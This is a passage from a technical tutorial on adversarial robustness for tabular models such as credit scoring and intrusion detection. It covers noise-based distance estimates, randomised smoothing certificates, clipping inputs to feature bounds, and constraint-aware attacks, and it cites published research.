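p = Φ(−|s| / (σ‖w‖₂)) = Φ(−m/σ)

Solving for the distance gives

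m = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. This number is negative for probabilities below one half, so the distance to the boundary is its absolute value times σ. For the refused loan applicant, noise with σ = 0.1 reverses the decision in 11.5% of draws. Φ⁻¹(0.115) is −1.2, so the boundary is 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 away. Dividing the score by the length of the weight vector gives the same answer, 0.6/5 = 0.12.

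At an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.33σ away. At 0.1% it is 3.09σ away, and at one in a million it is 4.75σ away. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ requires an error rate below two in a million.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to explain why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images. For a linear model with a 1% error rate under noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original input, however many features there are. The typical length of the noise is about σ√d, so it grows with the number of features d. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

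### The effect of the number of columns

Most tabular evaluations use an L∞ budget. An L∞ attacker breaks a linear model at ε = |s|/‖w‖₁. If all d weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, and the breaking budget is

ε = −σΦ⁻¹(p) / √d

At a 1% error rate this is 2.33σ/√d. The right-hand column of the table below uses the same formula to give the maximum error rate at which a row can survive an attack with a budget equal to the noise level.

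| Number of features | Budget that breaks a row with 1% noise errors | Noise error rate needed to survive ε = σ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16σ | below 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.52σ | below 4 in a million |
| 188 (Lending Club, after processing) | 0.17σ | below 1 in 10⁴² |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.042σ | below 1 in 10⁶⁶⁹ |

Random noise changes the score little because most of its effects cancel out. An attacker moves every feature in the harmful direction at once. With 20 features, the chance that independent noise moves all 20 in that direction is about one in a million.

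Noise can therefore protect a tabular model with few features much better than an image model. At the same noise level and error rate, the attack budget needed to break the model is about 12 times as large for 20 features as for a CIFAR-10 image. With four features, a bank could test a few thousand noisy copies and learn something useful about an attack of similar size to the noise. With 20, it would need about a million copies to tell whether the error rate is low enough, and with 188 it would need too many to be practical.

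Equal weights are the worst case for the defender. If the model relies on only a few columns, the effective number of columns is (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)², which ranges from 1, when one column has all the weight, to d, when all columns have equal weight. It is 3.24 for the four-feature credit model. A model with 188 columns that relies mainly on ten of them is closer to the 20-feature case than to the 188-feature one.

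A noise test should also match what the attacker can change. With noise on all four features, the error rate is 11.5%, which corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.12. If the bank adds noise only to income and loan amount, the error rate falls to 1.7%, which corresponds to a distance of 0.21. For an applicant who cannot alter the credit bureau's records, 0.21 is the correct distance, and 0.12 overstates the threat.

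### Ten copies of one signal

Noise training can greatly improve a model's results under noise without making an L∞ attack any harder. Suppose ten columns contain the same number, the score depends only on that number, with a total weight of 1, and one row's score is 0.2 from the threshold. The model can put all the weight on one column or 0.1 on each of the ten, and both versions give identical scores on clean rows.

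As with the two identical income columns, noise training favours the even split. With σ = 0.1 the two versions compare as follows:

| | All weight on one column | Weight spread over ten columns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the weights | 1 | 0.1 |
| L1 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate under noise | 2.3% | about 1 in 8 billion |
| L2 budget that breaks the row | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| L∞ budget that breaks the row | 0.20 | 0.20 |
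| Change needed in a single column | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Spreading the weight across ten columns averages out their independent noise and almost eliminates errors, but an L∞ attacker still needs a budget of only 0.2. An attacker who can alter only one column becomes much weaker, because they would need to change it by 2.0, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

How much spreading the weight helps depends on where the copies come from. If ten separate institutions report an applicant's income, falsifying one report achieves little. If the bank computes all ten columns from one answer on the form, a single lie changes them all, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Network traffic tables often contain columns like these, such as the standard deviation and variance of packet length, which are the same measurement in two forms.

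### Boundaries that are not flat

The distance formula can be badly wrong in either direction when the boundary is not flat. Boosted trees can create narrow strips where the decision differs from the decision on either side. Suppose a tree model correctly refuses an applicant with an income of €50,000 but would approve the same person with an income between €51,000 and €51,200. Noise with σ = 0.1 puts the applicant in that strip in only 0.8% of draws. From that rate, the formula estimates a distance to the boundary of 0.24, or €24,000, although the applicant needs to add only €1,000 to be approved.

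The formula can also underestimate the distance to the nearest error. Suppose a model with 20 features misclassifies all rows more than 6.13σ from the applicant's, and no others. Noise moves the row farther than that in 1% of draws, so the formula gives a distance of 2.33σ when the true distance is 6.13σ.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a bound that holds for every model, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If a model errs on a share p of the noisy copies of a row, with p below one half, then at least half of those copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. At a 1% error rate, that distance is 2.33σ. A flat boundary gives the largest distance the bound allows. The bound limits how robust a model can be on noisy inputs, but it gives no minimum distance from the clean row to an error, so a low error rate under noise cannot prove that the row is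 safe.

Ford and colleagues tested the linear formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, both for ordinary networks and for those trained with noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

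The fit is worse for individual images. The model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an attack that could choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level that the network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerable noise level more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. Ford and colleagues describe the gain in adversarial robustness from noise training as moderate.

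Training with noise also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new data with the same noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For another network, trained and tested with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. If the linear formula holds for those images, each is within a distance of 0.31 of an input that the network misclassifies.

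Ford and colleagues suggest using Gaussian noise as a basic check on other defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression, that researchers had already broken by working around their uninformative gradients. None of these defences improved accuracy under the noise. However, the check can raise false alarms. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L∞ changes, apparently because it learned to threshold the pixels, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

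### Noise 32 times as long as the attack

The best result for noise training comes from an artificial task with almost unlimited data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated 60-by-60-pixel images of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crosses itself. A program computed the labels, so all 66 million training images were labelled correctly.

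An ordinary network classified 98.75% of test images correctly, but only 12.86% under a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.15. A network that Kindermans and Staats trained on images with noise of σ = 0.08 classified 92.84% correctly under the same attack.

The noise in this experiment has a typical length of 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's budget ε, mostly because the images have 3,600 pixels. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation σ of only 0.08, and the attack is 1.9 times that size in its own direction. In a table with 20 features, the same ratio of σ to ε would give noise only about 2.4 times as long as the attack. The factor of 32 is therefore no guide to setting σ on a table, and the ratio of ε to σ is more useful.

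PGD remained far more effective than random noise of the same length, even against the network trained with noise. Kindermans and Staats also found that the defence was harder to maintain with more pixels. At a resolution of 120 by 120, noise training gave 96.50% accuracy at a budget of 0.15. Accuracy fell to 88.52% at 0.30, the doubled budget needed to keep the same change per pixel.

They attribute the protection to where adversarial examples lie. An attack on an ordinary network usually produces an image that the curve generator could not have made. When they restricted the attack to real curves and recomputed the true labels, the most effective attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Noise training fills the space around real images with labelled examples, so most attacked images now resemble ones the network was trained on. The remaining errors tend to be on curves that people also find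 difficult.

A bank should expect less protection from noise training than the curve network got. That network needed its enormous training set even to classify clean images well, and its clean accuracy was only 89.35% when Kindermans and Staats used about 33,000 images. They note that noise training was much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that ImageNet has fewer images and sometimes ambiguous labels. Credit data also have fewer examples and sometimes ambiguous labels.

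### An attack and equal-sized noise on network data

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) directly compares random and optimised changes to tabular data, using TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. The first two are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and classify new rows by reading a set of labelled examples, without further training. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

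The task was to separate harmless network traffic from attacks in two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 (75 features after screening) and N-BaIoT (114 features). Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and each reported figure averages five runs. Nassiri and colleagues standardised the features and set L∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 standard deviations.

For each of the three models, a small neural network was trained to imitate the model's output probabilities. The attack ran 50 steps of PGD against this substitute, and the altered rows were then given to the original model. For comparison, the same rows were changed with uniform random noise between −ε and ε. Both sets of altered rows were clipped to the range of values in the attacked sample. The gap is the share of initially correct rows that the attack flipped minus the share that the noise flipped.

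| Dataset | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 (its largest) |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, falling to 0.6 at ε = 0.50 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, rising to 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 (its largest), 38.6 at ε = 0.50 |

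The random and worst-case changes have the same limits and differ only in how their direction is chosen, so the gap between their rates measures what a noise test misses. The noise rate estimates how much of the permitted region around a row the model gets wrong, averaged over rows. The attack rate is the share of rows where a search found at least one error in that region. If the model is wrong in only 0.1% of a row's region, the row adds almost nothing to the noise rate but counts fully as a failure if the attack finds an error there. A gap of 54 points means that the attack flipped as many rows as noise of the same size did, plus another 54% of all rows.

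A small gap between the effects of noise and the attack can mean that the model withstands both or fails under both. TabICL's gap on CIC-IDS2017 almost disappears at ε = 0.50 because noise flips nearly as many rows as the attack. On N-BaIoT, its gap of 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 shows only that the attack was no better than noise at that budget.

The results also suggest that these models are far from linear models with equal weights. In such a model with 114 features, the worst-case change would move the score by about 18 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by uniform noise. If noise flipped a noticeable share of rows, the attack should therefore flip nearly all rows. On N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, however, noise flipped 26.1% of XGBoost's rows and the attack flipped only 64.7%. The model may rely on a few columns or have an irregular boundary. The attack was built on a substitute network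 and may also have missed errors in the tree model, in which case the true gap between noise and the worst-case change would be larger.

Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and did not enforce relations between features, so some altered rows may not be traffic anyone could send. They also say that the largest budgets may be unrealistic. The study shows how much an ordinary noise test can miss on tabular data, but it does not measure how much noise training would help, because none of the three models was trained with noise as a defence.

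### A vote with a provable radius

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, turns the error rate under noise into a guarantee for almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius within which this vote cannot change. If a two-class model gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, the vote stays the same for every change δ with

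‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof looks for the least favourable model:

1. Suppose the model refuses a share p of the noisy copies around a row x. The attacker moves the row to x + δ, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. Among all models that refuse a share p around x, find the one that refuses the smallest share around x + δ. It approves the copies that lie furthest in the direction of δ, so its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ.
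3. That model refuses a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the copies around x + δ.
4. The majority still refuses as long as this share is above one half, which gives the radius.

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winning class's share and p_B is the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without more information about the model.

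The two-class radius formula is the same as the linear distance formula because the least favourable model is linear. For the refused applicant, p = 88.5% and σ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.12, which equals the distance to the boundary. On a linear model, the vote always agrees with the ordinary prediction, so a bank using logistic regression can compute the distance from the weights without making noisy copies.

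Noise training alone carries no certificate because the theorem applies to the vote over noisy copies, whether or not the bank trained the model with noise. The tree model with the narrow strip refuses 99.2% of the noisy copies, so the vote is stable for any change shorter than 0.24. A change of 0.01 still flips a single prediction by the same model, because only the vote averages out the effect of the strip.

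The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test rows for which the vote is correct and its certified radius is at least a stated size. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, while ordinary accuracy was 67%. For an L∞ attacker, the radius is divided by the square root of the number of features, so a radius of 0.5 covers an L∞ budget of 0.11 with 20 features and 0.036 with 188.

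### The cost of the certificate

A bank cannot compute p exactly for a complicated model. It has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit, which restricts the radius even if every copy agrees. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)) for n copies:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
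| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of the image for each certificate. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Taking the vote without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%.

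Tabular networks are usually much smaller, so running the model on 100,000 noisy copies of a loan application may take little time. This is harder for a card payment that needs an answer in milliseconds, especially with a large model. The bank also needs a rule for close votes, such as sending them to an employee. An attacker can exploit that rule, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can make the vote too close for the system to decide.

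### Unequal noise for unequal features

An L2 ball treats a change of 0.1 in income like a change of 0.1 in late payments. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove a certificate for noise with a different standard deviation σⱼ on each feature. For two classes, the vote is stable when

√( Σⱼ (δⱼ/σⱼ)² ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

Dividing each feature by its own σⱼ makes the noise equal on all features, so the ordinary certificate applies on the new scale. On the original scale, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the features with the most noise.

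The feature-specific noise levels in the credit example are 0.05 for income, 0.04 for loan amount and zero for the two records that the applicant cannot change. With this noise, the model refuses all but about 1.4 in a million noisy copies of the refused applicant. If the bank draws 100,000 copies and all lead to a refusal, it can certify 3.81 on the right-hand side of the formula. The refusal then holds against a false increase in income of up to €19,000, a reduction in the loan of up to €7,600, or a combination such as about €13,000 and €5,000. With equal noise of 0.1 on all four features, the refusal is certified only against a false increase in income of up to €12,000, partly because that certificate also has to cover changes to the credit records. The certificate from feature-specific noise gives no protection if those records are wrong.

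Two such certificates can be hard to compare, because an ellipsoid is clearly better than a ball only if it contains the whole ball. When it doesn't, Eiras and colleagues compare volumes using the geometric mean of the noise levels. For tabular data, volume can mislead because a certificate can gain most of its volume from features that no attacker would change. Their method also chooses the noise separately for each image. This produces larger certified regions, but a major drawback is that the system has to keep a memory of earlier inputs to stay consistent.

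In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) tested unequal noise on spammer detection, using a table of Twitter accounts with 31 numeric features. They compared two networks adversarially trained against different changes: equal L2 changes for the first, and changes shaped by how the features vary together among legitimate users for the second. With equal noise, they certified 51.0% of samples for the first network and 61.8% for the second. Noise shaped by the legitimate users' data raised these shares to 66.5% and 90.1%.

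The equal and shaped certificates cover different regions, so these percentages don't show that the same attacker would fail more often. A certified account may be safe from changes typical of legitimate users but still open to an unusual change of the same length. Erdemir and colleagues also use a different radius formula, based on the distribution of the noise's total length. With 31 features, it gives a radius roughly three quarters as large as the formula of Eiras and colleagues does, so it appears more cautious than necessary.

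*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise with σ = 0.25 to only some of the features, using 20 noisy copies for the vote and 200 for the certificates. Under transferred PGD attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes the difference to a cautious bound, but part of it arises because measured robustness leaves out rows that the model already gets wrong, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. A stronger attack might also reduce the difference.

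Categorical features are hard to protect even with separate noise levels. To cover a switch from tenant to owner with 100,000 copies, the noise on those two one-hot columns needs a standard deviation of at least 0.37, which is enough to make the wrong entry the larger of the two in about 3% of copies. If there are only a few categories, a bank can instead add noise to the numeric features alone and repeat the vote for each category the applicant could claim. If all the votes agree, the smallest of the certified regions applies whichever category the applicant chooses.

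## What clipping inputs to feature bounds does and does not stop

Clipping works on one feature at a time. If feature j has a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ, its clipped value is

clip(xⱼ) = min(max(xⱼ, lⱼ), uⱼ)

The box is the set of rows in which every feature lies within its bounds. Clipping leaves a row in the box unchanged and moves any other row to the closest point in the box. In the four-feature credit model, where every scaled feature has bounds of 0 and 1, a claimed income of €10 million has a scaled value of 100. Clipping reduces it to 1, the scaled value of €100,000.

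Without clipping, that claim would add 200 to the score and outweigh any credit record, whereas clipped income can add at most 2. This limit means that some applicants will be refused whatever they claim. For example, an applicant with nine late payments and two years of credit history, who asks for €20,000 and can falsify only income and loan amount, could get the loan from a bank that doesn't clip by claiming any income above €215,000. With clipping, the best row this applicant can produce has a scaled income of 1 and a loan of 0, and it scores 2 − 3.6 + 0.1 = −1.5.

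For a linear score, the bank needs to check only that corner of the box. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that also aims for a corner when no row in the box reaches its linear approximation of the decision boundary. It chooses the corner closest to that approximation.

Most refusals have less margin. The refused applicant from the earlier sections earns €50,000 but scores +0.4 after claiming €100,000, which is within the bounds.

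Clipping inputs to the training range does not change the predictions of decision trees, including boosted trees. Every threshold in a tree lies between two values in the training data, so a value above the training maximum falls on the same side of each threshold as the maximum itself. Clipping can help linear models and most neural networks, because they extrapolate beyond the training data, sometimes wildly.

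### Clipping and the perturbation budget

An L∞ ball is the set of rows an attacker can reach by changing each feature by at most ε. If the clean row lies in the box, clipping maps the ball onto exactly the part of it inside the box. To prove this, let x be the clean row and x′ any row in the ball.

1. After clipping, x′ is in the box by definition.
2. Clipping never increases the distance between two numbers, and it leaves xⱼ where it is. So |clip(x′ⱼ) − xⱼ| ≤ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε, and the clipped row is still in the ball.
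3. Clipping leaves every row that is in both the ball and the box unchanged, so the attacker can still deliver all of those rows to the model.

Each feature of an attacked row can therefore take any value from max(lⱼ, xⱼ − ε) to min(uⱼ, xⱼ + ε), and no others. The same argument works for L2 budgets, because clipping never increases the change to any feature.

Clipping stops out-of-range values but adds no protection against an attack that already stays in range. A clipped model therefore has the same robust accuracy against an attacker who ignores the bounds as the unclipped model has against an attacker who respects them.

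Many benchmark attacks stay within the valid input range. Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that attackers in image classification are limited to the overlap between the norm ball and the range of valid pixel values. Nassiri and colleagues' attack on tabular network data also stayed within the range of the attacked sample, so clipping to any box containing that range would not have changed their results.

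In the credit example, the refused applicant's score is −0.6. With ε = 0.1, no feature gets near 0 or 1, so the attack raises the score to +0.3 whether or not the bank clips.

Another applicant has an income of €20,000, a requested loan of €35,000, no late payments and eight years of credit history. This applicant's score is also −0.6. The unrestricted attack again raises it to +0.3, partly by lowering late payments to −0.1 on the scaled axis, which means minus one late payment. Clipping restores that value to 0. The other three changes together add 0.5, so the score reaches only −0.1 and the bank refuses the loan.

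For a feature at 0, clipping cuts off only downward changes. Someone who wanted the bank to turn down a good applicant could still add a late payment. In general, the attacker's gain on a linear model is

Σⱼ |wⱼ| · min(ε, rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the distance from feature j to its bound in the direction that helps the attacker. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 loses only about 5% of its effect on average. One-hot columns lose much more because their entries always sit at 0 or 1. With weights of mixed sign, roughly half of an unrestricted attack's gain on such columns comes from values like −0.1 tenant. An evaluation that permits those values overstates the threat, and clipping will look like a strong defence in it.

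### Four operations that people call clipping

The defence clips every row submitted for scoring, whether legitimate or adversarial. An attack clips only the candidate rows it generates, to keep them within the limits set by the evaluation. Some training procedures also clip the noisy copies they create. The 2017 Gaussian augmentation defence bounds activations inside the network and does not clip the input.

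Careless clipping inside an attack can make a model look more robust than it is. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, for an L∞ budget, an attack can project a row onto the budget's ball and then clip it to the feature bounds, or do these steps in reverse order, and get the closest permitted row either way. For an L2 budget, both orders still give a permitted row, but it may not be the closest one.

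Clipping after projecting onto the budget can weaken an attack substantially under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose an applicant has a scaled income of 0.9 and a loan of 0.4, and the L1 budget is 0.3. The attack's next step would raise income by 0.4 and lower the loan by 0.1. The closest change within the budget raises income by 0.3 and leaves the loan unchanged. Clipping income to its upper bound of 1 then cuts the rise to 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the score. If the attack had projected onto the budget and the feature bounds together, it would have raised income by 0.1 and lowered the loan by 0.1, adding 0.4.

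Croce and Hein proved that the two-step shortcut always ends up at least as close to the clean row as the exact projection, and often closer. Replacing the shortcut with the exact projection improved nearly every attack they compared on CIFAR-10 models. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated robustness under L1 budgets.

### Where the bounds come from

| Source of bounds | Possible income bounds | Main weakness |
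|---|---|---|
| Physical or schema limits | At least €0, no upper limit | Often very wide or one-sided |
| Training minimum and maximum | €0 to €100,000 | One unusual row can set the bound |
| Percentiles of the training data | €0 to €75,000 (99th percentile) | Some honest rows lie outside |

Physical and schema limits follow from what a column means. A count of late payments can't be negative, and a network port number can't exceed 65,535. A value outside these limits is always an error or an attack, so enforcing them doesn't reduce accuracy. But they don't provide a useful upper limit on income or payment size.

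The training minimum and maximum are easy to compute, but they depend on the most extreme rows. If a single applicant in the training data earned €1 million, clipping would let anyone claim €1 million. An attacker who can get one row into the training data could widen the range.

Percentile bounds resist this, but they can also cause the model to reject honest applicants. Suppose the bank caps income at €75,000 and keeps the same weights. The refused applicant can no longer get the loan by lying about income alone, because the highest score that lie can produce is now −0.1. But an honest applicant who earns €90,000 and has the same loan, late payments and credit history scores +0.2 without the cap and −0.1 with it, so the bank refuses a loan it would have granted. After the cap, this applicant's row is identical to that of the refused applicant claiming €90,000, so no model could tell them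 apart.

The central result about the ball and the box assumes that the clean row is inside the box, but percentile bounds leave some clean rows outside it. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change a clean income of €90,000 to any value between €80,000 and €100,000. The cap turns all of these into €75,000, so the attacker cannot change the value that reaches the model. If the clean income is €80,000, the attacker can lower that value by €5,000, which is half the budget. For an applicant in the middle of the range, the cap has no effect at this ε.

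The share of rows that clipping changes grows quickly with the number of features. If the bank clips the lowest and highest 1% of values in every numeric feature and the features are independent, clipping changes 8% of rows with four features, 33% with 20 and 98% with 188. Related features tend to be extreme together, so real figures would be lower. The trainer should also clip the training rows to these bounds, since otherwise the model learns from extreme values that it will never receive in use.

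A milder version appears in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026). They cap extreme and non-finite values of network features at the 99.9th percentile, mainly to give two datasets a common numeric format. They compute the caps from the training network and apply them to both. Some packet and byte counts in the second network are too large for the first network's number formats, so the caps can lower values that come from real traffic.

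### Honest extremes and drift

If new rows come from the same distribution as the n training rows, the chance that a given feature falls outside its training range is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 training rows and 20 features, clipping to the training range should therefore change at most 0.4% of legitimate rows. If the rate is much higher, the population may have drifted, the data pipeline may be broken (for example, recording amounts in cents instead of euros), or someone may be probing the model.

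Silent clipping hides all three. It also gives an applicant who enters an income of €10 million the score of someone earning €100,000. Rejecting the row would leave that applicant with no score. But an attacker who knows the range will claim €99,000 instead, so rejection works better against careless attackers than careful ones.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, provide some evidence on flagging, although they flagged rows that broke rules about how features relate, learned from training data, not rows outside simple ranges. Among ordinary test rows, 1.7% broke the rules for network traffic and 0.45% for web pages in a phishing dataset, far below the rates for attacked rows. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network operators use violations as a filter for traffic that needs attention, and treat a rising violation rate as a sign of drift.

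A rule that flags 82% of attacks and 1.7% of legitimate rows still produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one row in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 5% of the flagged rows are attacks. Automatic rejection makes sense for values impossible under the schema. For values merely outside the training range, it seems better to clip the value the model receives, keep the original and flag the row for a person to check.

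### Clipping noisy copies

Gaussian noise pushes many values out of range, especially in columns with many zeros. For a feature at 0 with noise of σ = 0.1, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 puts half the noisy copies exactly at 0. The other half keep their positive noise, so the average rises to

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.04

On the late-payments column this is 0.4 of a payment. With a weight of −4, it lowers the average score of the noisy copies by 0.16, even though the applicant has no late payments. The effect fades quickly away from the bound:

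| Distance from the lower bound | Share of copies at the bound | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 2% | 0.001 |

Near the upper bound, clipping lowers the average by the same amounts. The clipped noise therefore shifts values near either bound towards the middle on average, and the link with ridge regression no longer holds, because the exact formula assumes noise that averages to zero. For a feature at its bound, clipping also halves the expected squared noise, which weakens the penalty on large weights there.

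No choice of random noise avoids this bias. If a feature is at 0 and every noisy copy must be 0 or higher, the average can stay at 0 only if there is no noise. Redrawing the noise until the value falls in range is worse than clipping because it raises the average by 0.08. The trainer can accept the bias, accept impossible copies such as −0.1 late payments, or add less noise to columns with many values at a bound. If the bank clips incoming rows, impossible copies train the model on inputs it will never receive.

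Clipping does not invalidate a randomised smoothing certificate. If the bank clips after adding the prediction-time noise, clipping is part of the classifier whose predictions are counted in the vote. If it clips the row before adding noise, clipping cannot enlarge the attacker's change, so the certified radius still holds.

### A box contains many impossible rows

A box limits each feature separately, so it cannot express a relation between features. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two columns of network data. The protocol is TCP or UDP, and the service is SSH (remote login), DNS (address lookup) or NTP (clock synchronisation). SSH needs TCP, NTP needs UDP, and DNS works with both. The box contains all six combinations, but only four are valid. Similarly, the amount, interest rate, term and instalment in a loan application can each be within bounds even though the instalment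 does not follow from the other three.

A defender who checks these relations can reject attacks that clipping lets through. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how many, using a network-intrusion dataset called NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, and a phishing dataset with 10. They learned rules by starting with a large set of possible ones and deleting every rule that any observed row broke, which left 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for phishing. They deliberately used the kind of rule that leaves the attacker the most freedom.

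They then ran PGD in steps of 0.01 per continuous feature, for a maximum change of 0.35. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the attacked rows broke a rule. They used a solver to try to repair each invalid row by changing up to 20% of its features. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

The figure depends partly on how Sheatsley and colleagues counted. The solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing rows, and they counted all of these as correctly classified. This is fair if the deployed system checks the rules and rejects rows that violate them, but a system that only clips would pass many of those rows to the model.

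The paper's alternative attack changes one influential feature at a time, so it disturbs fewer relations between features. At ten steps, nearly 60% of PGD's rows broke a rule, compared with at most 10% of the alternative attack's rows, almost all of which the solver repaired.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict the 2021 result. Its attacks on intrusion detectors obey rules about which features can occur with which protocol. When an attack switches a file-transfer service from a UDP version to a TCP version, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that doesn't belong to TCP to zero.

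For one NSL-KDD model, the attack tried to disguise 3,884 malicious rows as normal traffic. It succeeded on 99% to 100% of rows in each of the four attack categories, changing an average of about four features per row. When the attacker could control only five of the 41 features, chosen at random, the attack still succeeded just under 50% of the time. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, whereas the 2021 paper concludes that they add robustness.

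Both results can hold because the experiments gave the attacker different tasks. The 34% comes from an attack that ignored the rules and used a solver to fix violations afterwards. The 2020 attack followed the rules from the start. It could change only a limited number of features, but the size of each change was not tightly capped. Its table also had simpler rules and more features to choose from. Rules between features shrink the set of rows an attacker can use. An attack that doesn't account for them mostly produces rows outside that set, but one that does can still succeed with the rows that remain.

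Researchers at the University of Luxembourg found the same pattern on credit, malware, phishing and network data, according to TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications*. Attacks that ignored the constraints failed, while the evolutionary search MOEVA reached 100% success in some applications. The researchers also added features with complicated new constraints as a defence. Gradient attacks then almost never succeeded, but MOEVA recovered its earlier success rate when run for ten times as many rounds.

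Newer attacks repair rows while modifying them. The gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues recalculates any feature defined by a formula, such as the instalment, from the other features after every step. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds whole-number features towards their original value. For example, if an attack can change the number of late payments by at most 0.6 and moves it from 3 to 2.4, ordinary rounding would give 2, which exceeds the limit, while rounding towards the original value gives 3.

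Ben-Tov and colleagues learn the rules from data and use a solver to change attacked rows to satisfy them. They allow a rule to have a few exceptions, because one malformed row could otherwise eliminate a rule that holds for over 99% of the data. A defender who learns rules faces the same choice as with feature bounds. Allowing no exceptions is like setting a bound at the training maximum, which a single odd row can ruin, while allowing some is like using percentiles and will reject some legitimate rows.

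### An attack that moves towards ordinary traffic

Atif and Ali tested an attack that has little reason to leave the box. It moves a malicious network flow part of the way towards the average benign flow:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tμ

Here μ is the average of the benign training rows and t is the share of the distance covered. (The paper's symbol for t is ε, but t is not a perturbation budget in the sense used so far.) The attack then projects the result into a plausible range. Values cannot be negative, packet and byte counts must be whole numbers, retransmitted bytes cannot exceed total bytes, and categories such as the protocol stay fixed. The attack can change 23 of the 29 features.

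If the malicious flow and the benign average both lie within the feature bounds, so does every point on the straight line between them, and clipping to those bounds has no effect on the attack. The limit on retransmitted bytes also holds along this line if it holds in the original data, so checking it would not detect the attack either.

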